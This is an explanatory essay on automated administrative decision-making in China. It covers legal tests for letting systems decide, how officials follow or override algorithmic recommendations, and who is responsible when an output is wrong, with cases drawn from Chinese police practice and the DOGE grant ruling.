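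Chiu also asked the model whether elected representatives act within their official duties when they lobby officials outside the chamber, a bribery question that Taiwan's highest court had decided after the model's training data ended. When the question was put in the abstract, the model's answer leaned towards no. When Chiu explained that the issue was bribery, its answer was that such lobbying might count, which was closer to the court's. This may show sensitivity to the law's purpose, but the longer question also contained a strong hint. The same model, GPT-3.5, repeatedly failed a primary-school sum about apples. It is long outdated, so that failure matters little now, but a few plausible answers don't show that a model is fit to decide cases.

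Chiu would allow an imitating system to decide alone on three conditions:

- A statute authorises the transfer of power to the system.
- The agency confirms beforehand that the system performs as well as a qualified person.
- A human can still make the final decision when someone seeks a remedy, because the system may repeat old biases and cannot decide that an established practice should change.

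Chiu does not require anyone to explain the model's inner workings. An official has to give facts, law and reasoning, not an account of their brain activity, and Chiu thinks the same should be enough for a machine. This is persuasive if the reasons are used to check the result, since a reviewer can compare them with the file. It is less persuasive if they are meant to reveal what drove the decision. A model trained on past fines could have learned that firms from one district usually pay more, then write a plausible justification that never mentions the district. An official can hide a motive too, but a reviewer can at least question the official.

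Chiu worries much more about systems that discover correlations. In his example, a bank finds that people who buy protective pads for their furniture tend to repay their loans. Buying pads does not make anyone more reliable, but the bank may still profit by lending only to people who have bought them. An agency that decided this way could not justify its refusals if it kept the reason secret, but if it published the reason, applicants would buy pads and the prediction would stop working.

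Outside auditors could check that the correlation is real without publishing it, but the applicant would still not get a reason. Publishing it is safer when the factor is hard to change, such as a person's education or past employment. But race and sex are also hard to change, and using them would often be unlawful discrimination.

Chiu also objects that the correlation would in effect become a law, "no pads, no loan", that applied to every applicant although no legislature had debated or passed it. He rejects the use of bare probabilities to hold people responsible for something they have done, but accepts that they can be a reasonable basis for preventing future harm. Even then, he worries that this kind of prevention has no natural limit. If a model found a link between certain traits and violence, a government could ban people with those traits from the metro before they had done anything.

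The distinction helps separate a model that drafts reasons for a fine from one that scores benefit applicants for fraud. It is less useful when one model does both, as the example of the firms from one district shows.

### Decisions that people owe to each other

All the tests so far would allow some automation if the system were good enough. The philosopher Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that even a correct automated decision may wrong a person. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who have duties to particular people because of their roles, and she is not writing about China. But she also mentions someone refused coverage for a life-saving treatment, a decision close to the work of a Chinese insurance bureau.

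Susienka's argument starts from "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are due simply because they are people. She argues that a decision that could change someone's life requires another person to understand what it means for that life and take responsibility for the decision. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and argues that a system cannot do it because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability. She also objects that a system judges a person by statistics about other people, when that person deserves a judgment about their own case.

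She thinks the officials lose something as well. Those who have to apply a harsh rule to someone in front of them may start to wonder whether the rule is right. If they hand such cases to a system, they get less practice at judging and feel less responsible for the result.

Hao would keep algorithms out of decisions about important interests such as personal liberty. He cites the German legal philosopher Arthur Kaufmann, who imagined a computer judge that would apply equality mechanically, like a Lady Justice who cannot see the individual before her.

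One reply is that people also need decisions quickly. A family waiting four months for an allowance may not feel respected just because a human will eventually read its file. Fu adds that automation applies the rules equally and restrains arbitrary officials, and that officials, too, overlook individual circumstances. Susienka concedes that delay may sometimes justify automation and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine. But she fears that governments will then stop trying to improve their officials.

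Chiu disagrees more fundamentally. He sees no reason to protect the state's own freedom of moral judgement, because the rule of law is supposed to limit the influence of an official's personal will. He discusses a parking officer in Wisconsin who chose not to ticket a driver who had left his car overnight and walked home after drinking. Chiu argues that a good enough system could learn this leniency if the law allows it, and that the officer has gone outside the law if it does not. He makes an exception for lethal force, which he would keep under direct human control.

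Chiu is right that a machine could reach the same result as the officer, but that does not answer Susienka's claim, which is about who owes the decision to whom. Her argument has less force when automation is compared with real bureaucracies rather than ideal ones, since an official who approves two hundred refusals in a morning also takes little moral responsibility for them. Her standard would rule out that practice as well as full automation. It also has little to do with a 200-yuan parking fine, which hardly changes anyone's life.

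### Three cases

The tests can be compared on a sole trader's registration, a refused allowance and the furniture factory's fine of 415,000 yuan. Suppose an agency must pay an allowance to anyone whose monthly income is below 900 yuan. A widow receives a monthly pension of 600 yuan, and her brother sends her 500 yuan a month to repay a loan. The system counts both as income and refuses her the allowance.

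| Test | Registration | Refused allowance | Factory's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law dictates the result | Allowed | Allowed, if "income" is clearly defined | Not allowed |
| Consent | Allowed, if the counter stays open | Allowed only if she can get an official without a long delay | Allowed only if the owner agrees |
| Statutory authorisation | Needs a statute | Needs a statute | Needs a statute |
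| Fu | Consent | Consent for a fixed income rule, a detailed statute for machine learning | Authorisation for the published formula, a detailed statute for machine learning |
| Chiu | No special objection to fixed rules | Three conditions for imitation, no secret fraud scores | Three conditions for imitation |
| Susienka | No objection | Probably needs a person | Little to say about a company |

The registration causes the least disagreement. Only those who want a statute for every automated decision would object, and they would stop objecting once the legislature passed one. Most of the concerns are also weaker when the system grants what the person asked for. An agency could therefore let the system approve applications by itself but send every refusal to an official. This would not work for a limited quota, where approving one applicant means refusing another, or for a permit that harms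 the neighbours.

The tests give different answers about the allowance. The usual test allows a system to refuse a widow the money she lives on if the law dictates the result, because the agency then has no discretion. But the system has probably made a mistake, because a repaid loan is not normally income, and an official might discover the mistake by asking what the payments are for. Susienka's argument would apply even if the 500 yuan were wages and the refusal were correct. Fu's scheme is also too permissive here. He expects legislatures to authorise machine learning more readily for benefits than for penalties, because benefits favour the recipient, but a refused benefit can hurt far more than a small fine.

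The answers are almost reversed for the factory. The law lets officials set the fine within a tenfold range, so the no-discretion test rules out automation. The argument from dignity barely applies to a company, though it would matter more for a family workshop that the fine might close. Fu would let the legislature decide, but his own criteria suggest that it should not allow automation here. The factory's fine, unlike a speeding fine, also depends on how much credit the manager deserves for shutting down the boiler. Chiu could accept automation if the agency could show that a model had learned to make this assessment as well as experienced officials do. The legislature would also have to drop the Penalty Law's requirement that the agency's head examine such a case.

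## How officials respond to a system's recommendation

Having an official decide the widow's allowance or the factory's fine helps only if the official handles the platform's output well. The courier's work-injury claim, in which the tool wrongly marked the blood sugar tests as unrelated to the injury but was right about the diabetes tablets, illustrates four ways an official can respond. This time, we assume the surgeon's notes are in the file.

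A careful reviewer reads the notes, pays for the tests and refuses the tablets. A reviewer with automation bias accepts both marks, although the notes contradict one of them. In selective adherence, a reviewer may also accept both marks, but because they already believe that couriers pad their claims. The same reviewer would have checked those marks on a teacher's bill. In a needless override, a reviewer who distrusts the software pays for the tablets as well. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a system's advice despite good evidence for relying on it.

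### How an experiment tells them apart

A single decision rarely shows which of these happened, since a reviewer who accepts a correct mark may never have opened the file. Experimenters therefore need to give participants both correct and wrong recommendations and count how often they follow each. They also need to supply evidence against the wrong ones, because a participant who accepts a wrong output without it may just lack information. To detect selective adherence, they keep the case the same and randomly change the person in it, for instance by using a name from a different ethnic group.

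The rates in this table are invented, but they show what each pattern would look like.

| Pattern | Correct outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful use | 95% | 10% |
| Automation bias | 95% | 70% |
| Needless override | 50% | 10% |
| Selective adherence | 95% if the output fits the official's beliefs, 50% if not | 70% if it fits, 10% if not |

An agency's overall acceptance rate is a poor guide to these patterns. If 5 outputs in 100 are wrong, the careful officials in the table accept about 91 outputs, and the officials with automation bias accept about 94. These rates are similar, although the careful officials catch nearly all the mistakes and the others miss most of them.

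A participant might also have made the same mistake without the system's recommendation. Experimenters can check this by asking for an answer before they show the recommendation, or by including a comparison group that gets no recommendation. Other experiments compare a system's advice with the same advice from a human expert, which tests only the narrower question of whether people trust software more than a person. If participants blindly follow both, this comparison shows no difference.

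### The Dutch experiments and later work

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), the usual reference point, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. They received a prediction about the teachers, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants did not follow the prediction more often when it was attributed to the algorithm than when it was attributed to the expert.

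The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group. This happened about equally with both sources, so the prejudice did not depend on the software.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither pattern. Liu and colleagues present selective adherence as a finding about officials, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found it only in the earlier sample. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying on automated systems, wrongly treated thousands of parents as benefit fraudsters. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the public.

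In an experiment by Selten and colleagues, Dutch police officers trusted a system's recommendations more when these confirmed their own professional judgement. The experiment is cited in *人工智能时代的街头官僚* (Huang, Ma and Wu, 2026), a review of 189 Chinese and English papers on AI and frontline officials. This selective trust can be useful, because an experienced officer may be right to reject a strange suggestion. But it also means that officers are less likely to accept advice that would correct their own mistakes.

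Selten and colleagues found that explanations did not increase the officers' trust. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that may help explain why explanations often change little. In that analysis, explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task unaided and people had a reason to check. A note beside the courier's blood sugar tests would help if it pointed to the relevant page of the surgeon's notes, but a paragraph about how the model classifies treatments probably would not.

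Other studies have measured both automation bias and its opposite, the rejection of correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Wrong advice misled 143 members of the public (9.0 per cent) and 20 cadets (3.9 per cent). Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

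The cadets' training may have protected them, but so may the qualities that got them into West Point. Neither seems to have made them equally willing to accept good advice. The percentages do not measure the chance that a reviewer misses a mistake, since they also depend on how often participants received wrong advice.

Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it, but more experience does not steadily improve their judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify something in a national security setting with help from an adviser. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If officials behave the same way, a short training course could lead those who distrust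 AI to rely on it too much.

All these tasks are easier to score than many administrative decisions. An experimenter knows whether a participant has identified an object correctly, but there is no established correct answer for how much leniency the factory's manager deserves. Even when an experiment shows that officials move towards the platform's figure, researchers cannot always tell whether the move is a mistake.

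### What Chinese experiments have measured

Ling, He and Wang (2025), in *AI算法视域下决策建议来源对验证性信息偏差的影响*, ran four experiments on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports a decision one has already made. Participants showed less of this bias after advice from an AI than after advice from a person, and how certain they felt partly explained the difference. When the advice came after an initial decision, its source made no clear difference. This suggests that AI advice can leave people more open to contrary evidence, though the experiments were not specifically about officials.

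Studies with Chinese civil servants have more relevant participants, but they are less directly about how officials respond to a system's recommendation. Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, asked 214 civil servants and 220 citizens to judge AI-edited messages. *Digital Technology, Meritocracy and Rent-seeking, Experiment in China* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with more than 2,000 civil servants on why local officials pursue digital projects. Liu and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which community workers welcomed AI although it threatened their discretion.

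A civil servant's opinion of a tool does not show whether they check its recommendations. None of these studies shows how often Chinese officials accept a wrong output when the case file contains evidence against it. Huang, Ma and Wu list officials' non-cooperation with algorithms and use of loopholes as subjects for future research.

### Officers who cannot change the output

Unlike participants in most experiments, Chinese police officers sometimes cannot reject a system's advice, according to Shi Lidong (2022), whose *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* examines automation in public security largely through court cases. A central policy from 2016 called for police to handle all cases online, except those involving state secrets. If the system blocks a step, an officer may have to stop work on the case or select an option that does not match the facts.

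Such problems can last a long time, as happened with car inspections. Under the Road Traffic Safety Law, the police must issue an inspection certificate if the car is safe and the owner supplies the registration and insurance documents. Nobody may add other conditions. But officers using the Ministry of Public Security's traffic system could not print the certificate until the owner had dealt with any outstanding traffic violations.

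Owners sued, and local police lost many of the cases. The Supreme People's Court had already said in 2007 that unresolved violations were not a reason to refuse a certificate. Local police reported the problem to their superiors but could not get the system changed. Some could not carry out a court's judgment against them because the software still would not print the certificate.

Judging by results alone, the officers followed the system every time. But they knew about the mistake, so it would be wrong to call this automation bias.

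Shi attributes much of the problem to who builds and controls the software. The police in Futian, a district of Shenzhen, once counted the systems their frontline officers used every day.

| Who built the system | Number |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 16 |
| Guangdong province | 19 |
| Shenzhen city | 25 |
| Futian district | 10 |
| **Total** | **70** |

Local officers mostly enter data and use the results, while police at city level and above manage and maintain the systems. This is based on a count from one district in a book published in 2017, so the proportions may be different now. A ministry can build a system that lets local officers correct it. Otherwise, they have to persuade someone several levels above them to make the correction.

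### Citizens whose corrections do not spread

Shi argues that automated equipment governs citizens as well. In one case, police in Zhaotong, Yunnan, entered a woman named Wang Li in their database as a drug user after someone had used her identity. When she complained, they deleted the entry and gave her a certificate confirming the mistake, but the household registration and traffic systems had already received the information. She could not get a residence permit, and she lost her driving licence. The local police asked their superiors three times to remove the remaining records, without success.

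The officers in this case examined the output, recognised that it was wrong and said so in writing, but their judgement had no effect outside their own database.

In a 2018 case from Shanghai, the traffic system marked Lu Yafang's car as due for scrapping because it had missed three inspection cycles. The car had missed them because a third party had unlawfully seized it during a private dispute. The software did not take account of this reason, which an official would have learned by asking her.

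Officers who can reject an output do not always use that power. Citing research on traffic enforcement, Shi reports that officers still rely heavily on camera records and often ignore drivers' explanations or check them only as a formality. He considers this both a less visible form of control and a kind of laziness disguised as technology.

Shi's examples show that these failures happen, but they are little evidence of how common they are. Lawsuits tend to come from people for whom something went wrong, and by his own account the police have adopted automation more deeply than other agencies. A selection of police cases can't support his general picture of "technological tyranny" (技术专制).

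### Why an official might follow an output they doubt

An official who overrides the platform and makes a mistake bears the blame alone, whereas one who follows a mistaken recommendation can point out that it came from the software, that superiors approved the software, and that colleagues would have done the same.

A small calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that an official suffers 1 unit of trouble for following a wrong output and 5 for a mistaken override, and that any override adds 0.5 in paperwork. Let *p* be the official's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong.

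expected cost of following = *p*

expected cost of overriding = 5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.5

Overriding is better for the official only when *p* is above about 92 per cent. An official who is 80 per cent sure that the platform is wrong would still do better to follow it. Even if both kinds of mistake led to a loss of 1 unit, the paperwork alone would keep the threshold at 75 per cent.

This example uses invented values, and most officials also care about getting the decision right, but it shows how self-protection differs from automation bias. An official with automation bias trusts the output too much, while this one follows it despite distrusting it. Better information about the software's errors might help an official who trusts it too much. An official acting out of self-protection would need an easier way to override the output, or less to fear from doing so.

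Shi describes a Chinese practice that would discourage officials from overriding a system. When a system's decision conflicted with an official's, agencies often gave the system's decision more weight. They regarded the machine as impersonal and had introduced it partly to supervise officials. An override can then look like the behaviour the system was meant to prevent.

In research on predictive policing, which uses past data to direct patrols, Huang, Ma and Wu find a similar concern that officers who go against the system's advice face a greater risk of blame. They add that an official can defend a bad result by pointing to the algorithm, even if they followed it only because it suited them. This defence can therefore hide selective adherence, whether or not it succeeds legally.

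Accountability can also make officials more careful. *Computer Says No* (2021), on organisations' responsibility for decisions made with algorithms, reports that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and consider more information. The effect probably depends on what officials have to account for. They learn not to override the platform if the agency asks for reasons only when they do, but they have a reason to check the case file if they may also have to justify accepting a recommendation.

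### Caseloads, rankings and lost skill

The fork on the Foshan expressway had about 485 recorded violations a day. Assuming one minute per recording, one person would need just over eight hours to check a day's violations from this single location. Assuming ten seconds, it would take about 80 minutes, but that is hardly enough time per recording to look for a missing road marking or consider why the driver changed lanes.

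*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of risk scores at an American child-abuse hotline, notes findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on a system's recommendations. Officials face both conditions when they have little time to decide a difficult case, which is also when their independent judgement would be most useful.

Chinese city platforms may add to the pressure by scoring officials. Huang, Ma and Wu cite research on city management systems that score response speed, processing efficiency and public feedback. An agency could use such scores to rank offices by how many cases they complete. An official who spends an afternoon checking one doubtful output would then lower the office's rank, while a wrong decision might never affect its score.

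This consequence is an inference, since the research describes the scoring but does not measure its effect on overrides. Some evidence comes from welfare-to-work services abroad, where staff faced penalties for uploading documents late and put paperwork ahead of helping their clients.

Spatola describes experiments in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. He gives no sample sizes or effect sizes in the article, and his participants were not Chinese officials.

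This is evidence of lost vigilance, which is different from lost skill. An official may stop checking bills but still know how to read one. To measure skill, an agency would have to test officials without the system, before they start using it and again some years later. Liu and colleagues describe a possible spiral in which dependence on algorithms erodes officials' expertise, leaving them less able to question the next output. This is plausible, but they argue it from the literature and do not measure it. Liu Xing's worry about penalty calculators has the same limitation.

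New recruits may be the greater concern, because they may never have learned to handle cases without the system. Some officials already delegate much of their writing to AI. A former organiser for the Communist Youth League told the newsletter behind ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* that they were using DeepSeek for more than 80 per cent of speeches and meeting summaries by the end of 2025. This is one person's account, and speeches and summaries do not decide anyone's claim. But drafting a penalty notice requires an official to connect the facts to the law, and an official who only edits AI drafts gets less practice at this.

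| Pressure to follow the system | What researchers or agencies have documented in China | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Software that officers cannot correct | Court cases and Futian's list of systems | How often it happens across government |
| Greater personal risk from an override | Shi's account of agencies preferring the system's decision | How much it changes officials' choices |
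| Caseload | Counts such as Foshan's | Time per case and its effect on mistakes |
| Ranking by completion rate | Scoring of speed and efficiency on city platforms | Use of such a ranking, and whether it leads to fewer overrides |
| Loss of skill | Mainly concerns and individual accounts | Whether officials become worse at deciding |

### Evidence that officials resist systems

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline public employees about algorithmic tools and found that they most often combined a tool with their own judgement. The next most common response was to avoid the tool, and they rarely deferred to it. Interviewees may exaggerate their independence, so their answers are weaker evidence than a record of what they did.

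*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines decisions by staff at a child-abuse hotline, where a technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging because the staff were doing their real jobs. However, they also had information from the calls that gave them reason to doubt a score, while the reviewer who sees only the courier's final total has no comparable information.

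Some systems leave officials little choice but to use their judgement. Huang, Ma and Wu describe a study of invoice fraud in a Chinese municipality, "City S", where an algorithm generated tasks for tax staff without specifying how to handle the risk. The staff had to decide this themselves, so the system arguably gave them more discretion. A similar warning with a proposed penalty might have reduced their discretion.

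Officials can also work around a system before it produces anything. Huang, Ma and Wu cite research from Denmark in which some welfare staff chose not to record how they classified clients, which left gaps in the data for AI. In another study, only supervisors could grant exceptions in an online system, but frontline staff still used their discretion to decide which requests to pass on, and the system's records could not show this.

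This kind of resistance does not always benefit citizens. A welfare worker may leave out a label because it would unfairly stay on a client's file for years, or because a supervisor would object to it, and the system's records look the same in either case.

The same technology can also have different effects in different organisations. Liu and colleagues report research that contrasts an "algorithmic cage", which standardises work and strengthens control from above, with an "algorithmic colleague", which supports professional judgement. Predictive policing in Amsterdam was an example of an algorithmic colleague. The researchers attributed the difference to social norms and to how each organisation interpreted the system, not to its technical features.

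### When the output corrects the official

Overriding a system does not improve a decision if the official's own judgement is worse than the system's. Penalty calculators can include circumstances that a tired inspector would overlook, and they make it harder for inspectors to do favours. Another possible benefit is the lower confirmation bias that Ling, He and Wang found after AI advice.

The Dutch police experiment weakens this hope. If officers mainly accept recommendations that confirm their own views, a fair system will least influence the officers whose views are unfair. A biased system could still do harm by giving those officers an apparently neutral reason to act on their views.

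Huang, Ma and Wu describe software in China's petition system that analyses petitioners' written complaints, emotional language and movements, then gives each person an "extremism index" and a profile. An official who already considers a petitioner a troublemaker may find a high score convincing and dismiss a low one. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens among the officials who use the software. A researcher could show them the same complaint with randomly assigned scores and ask how they would handle it.

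### How far laboratory results apply to offices

Experiments can show that a response is possible and identify some of its causes, but they are much less reliable for estimating how many wrong outputs a Chinese bureau accepts. The 9 per cent figure, for example, comes from the American public and is not a reliable estimate for work-injury claims in Shenzhen.

Some differences between experiments and real offices probably make officials worse than experimental participants at catching a system's errors. An experiment may last half an hour, while an official can see the same kind of output thousands of times. If the output is nearly always correct, checking it begins to feel pointless. Experimenters also tend to show participants the contrary evidence, whereas a real reviewer may have to request it, for example by asking a hospital for a surgeon's notes.

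Officials also have some advantages over experiment participants in dealing with bad advice. They know their local area, can telephone the applicant and may remember earlier mistakes by the same system. Evidence from the child-abuse hotline suggests that such knowledge can matter. Officials also have more to lose by accepting bad advice than a participant with a hypothetical case, because they may have to face the person affected.

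The results could also differ in China because of its institutions. Huang, Ma and Wu suggest that a culture of hierarchy may strengthen AI's control over frontline officials, and that these officials already face pressure from superiors to carry out policies and from residents who want help. They propose this as a subject for research. Hierarchy could also weaken AI's control, because officials who are reluctant to contradict a ministry's software may be quick to check its outputs carefully if the ministry tells them to and gives them the time.

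## Who is responsible when the output is wrong

When a platform's output leads to a wrong decision, the citizen may claim money from the agency, a disciplinary body may punish an official, and the agency may try to recover its loss from the company that built the software. Each of these has its own test, so an agency can owe a refund even if every official was careful, and an official can deserve discipline even if the supplier's code caused the mistake.

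### What the agency owes the citizen

Under the Administrative Litigation Law, the defendant is the agency that made the decision. A driver who disputes a camera fine therefore sues the traffic police, regardless of who built the camera.

A person who loses money through an unlawful decision can also claim under the State Compensation Law, which covers unlawful fines, revoked licences and orders to close a business. The claimant must show that the decision was unlawful and caused the loss, but need not prove that any official was careless. An agency therefore cannot defend an unlawful decision by showing that it relied on a system's output, such as a reading from a faulty camera.

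The compensation is modest. Suppose the furniture factory pays its 415,000 yuan fine and a court then cuts it to 235,000 yuan because the original amount was manifestly improper. The bureau has to return 180,000 yuan with interest at the bank deposit rate. At 1 per cent, a year's interest is 1,800 yuan. If paying the fine left the owner without enough money to take on an order, he would probably get nothing for the lost profit, since the law generally covers only direct losses. Since 2022 the Supreme People's Court has counted a vehicle's operating losses while it is off the road as direct losses, which could help a haulier who could not get an inspection certificate because the police's software blocked it.

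Claims become more complicated when agencies share data. Police in Zhaotong wrongly listed Wang Li as a drug user, and her driving licence was cancelled. The natural defendant is the authority that cancelled it, although another office created the false entry. She should not have to wait for the two offices to agree on who should have corrected the entry.

### Which official faces discipline

Whether an official is disciplined depends on fault. In 2005 the State Council's General Office told agencies to set up an "enforcement responsibility system" (行政执法责任制), in which each agency assigns its enforcement duties to particular posts and holds the people in those posts to account. An official who enforces the law wrongly may face anything from criticism or retraining to the loss of their enforcement qualification. Under the 2020 law on disciplining public officials, those who cause harm by neglecting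 their duties or performing them incorrectly can receive penalties from a warning to dismissal. Neglect of duty is a crime if it causes heavy enough losses.

Several people usually handle a case. The Ministry of Public Security's 2016 rules on police errors divide responsibility among the officer who handled the case, the forensic expert, the reviewer and the approver, according to the part each played in the mistake. An approver who rejects a subordinate's correct advice is responsible for that decision. These four roles suit a case handled on paper, but they leave out the person who chose the software and the engineer who configured it.

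After an agency compensates someone, the State Compensation Law also requires it to recover some or all of the cost from staff who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. An officer who confirms a month of alerts without opening a picture is much closer to gross negligence than one who makes an ordinary mistake, such as misreading one digit of a number plate at the end of a shift. However, the law has no specific definition of gross negligence for people who work with software.

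Lifelong accountability (终身责任追究) comes from the State Council's 2019 regulations on major policy decisions and is limited to those decisions. Leaders who breach the required procedure remain answerable after changing jobs or retiring if the resulting decision is a serious error that causes heavy losses. Those who objected when the leadership discussed the decision can have their responsibility reduced or removed. These rules do not apply to an officer who signs a wrong fine, but they could apply to a mayor who pushed through a citywide platform without the required risk assessment, if the government had classed the project as a major decision.

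Officials also have some protection for honest mistakes. In 2018 the Communist Party's General Office told disciplinary bodies to distinguish between errors caused by inexperience in a reform and knowing breaches of the rules, and between unintentional errors and acts for private gain. An office has a good claim to leniency if it tries out a drafting model where no rule forbids it, tests the model and reports its failures. An officer who uses a camera record without checking it has a much weaker claim, because Article 41 of the Penalty Law expressly requires the check.

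### "The system said so"

Two articles from the Chinese business outlet Yicai attacked this excuse in 2026. One, *别把所有锅都甩给AI* by the editor Qin Xin'an, begins with a public-service poster in Linfen, Shanxi, that showed a pedestrian whose head and feet pointed in different directions and a broom sticking out through a street cleaner's rubbish bag. An AI had generated the picture, and nobody had stopped it from being put up. The local government admitted the mistake, called in and reprimanded the department and the advertising company, and replaced the poster.

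In his title, Qin tells readers not to throw every "pot" at AI, a reference to the Chinese expression for taking the blame, "carrying the pot" (背锅). He argues that AI is a tool without legal personality, so its users or provider bear the legal consequences, and that the department should answer for the poster because it failed to check. This is correct but incomplete. A government department has many users, and Qin does not distinguish the clerk who approved the poster from the manager who told the clerk to approve forty posters that day.

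Yicai magazine's *AI能背锅吗？* ("Can AI carry the blame?", 2026) describes an American case in which staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) pasted grant summaries into ChatGPT, asked whether they related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and cancelled more than 1,400 grants based on the answers. According to the magazine, the government later tried to shift responsibility to the AI, but the judge rejected this. The article concludes that AI has no will of its own and no fear of consequences, so the final check and signature always belong to a person.

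Judge Colleen McMahon issued the ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had terminated the grants, worth more than $100 million, in early April 2025. CBS News reported that DOGE staff acknowledged examining no applications or underlying materials when choosing which grants to flag, and that they used ChatGPT to help produce reasons for the terminations. They also never told the chatbot what they meant by DEI, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

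McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds: the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE had no statutory power to select and terminate the grants. All three would apply even if the staff had sorted the grants by hand. The plaintiffs also complained that nobody considered the grants individually, which is closer to the Chinese magazine's point, but that complaint is not among the three grounds. The case is therefore a good example of officials not checking an output, but weaker authority for a general legal duty to check one. In May it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*.

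The ruling is more useful on who decided. Formally, the NEH's acting chair cancelled the grants. But the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, quotes on its website an email to DOGE acknowledging that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". McMahon found that DOGE officials had exercised "decisive authority".

### When reliance is reasonable

The same ruling describes officials who had good reason to rely heavily on others' work. Applications to the NEH normally pass through expert panels, staff recommendations and a national council before they reach the chair. The agency's acting chairman at the time of the lawsuit testified that chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time because they trusted the peer review. A high rate of agreement is not neglect when competent people have examined each case and the official knows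 how they did it.

A platform can deserve similar trust, but only if someone has tested it for the task. Testing is mainly the agency's job, since an officer cannot recalibrate a speed camera and can reasonably rely on a current certificate. The test must also have covered the kind of case being decided, because a model that reads typed invoices accurately may do badly with a surgeon's handwriting.

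The official is responsible for noticing signs of trouble and making a check that could reveal the mistake. For example, an official reviewing a draft penalty notice should compare it with the interview record, because checking the spelling won't reveal an invented fact. If the file contains an objection from the person affected, the official has to consider it, however reliable the system has been.

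| What happened | The official who signed | Who else may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| A certified camera has a hidden defect and records the wrong speed, but the record looks normal | Reasonable reliance | The supplier or the testing body |
| The picture shows a hand at the driver's ear and no phone, and the officer confirms the offence | Neglect | A supervisor who allowed ten seconds per picture |
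| The reviewer's screen hides the deductions from the courier's claim | Little or no fault | Whoever designed the screen |
| The surgeon's notes are attached, and the reviewer has time to read them but does not | Neglect | Perhaps nobody |
| The factory's manager explains that the boiler heated a nursing home, and the officer ignores this | Neglect | The agency head, if the head approved the fine without examining it |

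In all five cases, the agency still has to correct the decision for the citizen.

Sometimes the official has to follow the software. Under the Civil Servant Law, an official who believes that an order is wrong may say so to a superior. If the superior insists, the official must carry out the order and the superior is responsible for the consequences, unless the order is obviously unlawful. A locked field in a ministry's system works like an order, though it is not literally one. The local police who could not print inspection certificates, and who reported the problem to their superiors, acted much as this law provides. Once courts had ruled against them, they could hardly claim that refusing a certificate was lawful, but only those who controlled the software could change the result.

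An official is free to reject a recommendation. An official who doubts a proposed fine and has the power to change it, but signs anyway, cannot claim to have followed an order.

### When the last signatory could not have known

If an investigation into a bad decision starts with the officer who signed it, it can easily stop there. That officer probably didn't choose the system, cannot see how it weighs the facts, and may have had less than a minute for the case. Punishing the officer won't fix the software, so the next officer could approve the same mistake.

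It also suits superiors, who can take credit for the faster work while the official at the bottom carries the risk. An agency can avoid blame by shifting it to one of its own officials, though the usual worry is that officials will shift it to a machine.

City News Service's *Using AI at Work* describes a private employment dispute in Beijing that shows how a court may respond to this. Wu, a legal employee at an insurance company, uploaded a table of audit issues to an AI tool that her manager had recommended. A month later, the company dismissed her for creating a serious risk of disclosure. The Chaoyang District People's Court found the dismissal unlawful because the company had neither set rules for using AI nor trained her. The case concerned confidentiality and labour law, so it does not govern the discipline of officials. But an agency that gives officials an AI tool without rules or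 training would have similar difficulty calling its use misconduct.

Yicai magazine observes that AI multiplies the material managers have to check, and that polished writing no longer shows that anyone has thought about the content. It still insists that whoever signs is responsible for everything. That is reasonable for an author, who can decide to write less, but an official cannot choose to receive fewer cases. Whoever sets the caseload should therefore share the responsibility when there are too many cases to read.

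The unfairness argument applies only to what the official could not see or change. An officer who knows nothing about a model's weights can still see that there is no phone in the picture. If opaque software excused every mistake, officials would have less reason to open the file.

### Futian's guardians

Futian district in Shenzhen has assigned a named official to each of the 70 "AI employees" it introduced in February 2025. These are user accounts on a language-model system, and they cover 240 functions, such as writing minutes, routing work orders and turning interview records into draft enforcement documents.

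The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2025年5月26日深圳職務考察報告* (2025) records what Futian's data bureau told visiting legislators in May 2025. The bureau said that an AI employee cannot decide alone and that each has a "guardian" (监护人) from the permanent government staff. An output takes effect only after the guardian confirms it, and the guardian is responsible if something goes wrong. Futian had issued its interim rules on such systems in September 2024, before news of the AI employees spread in 2025.

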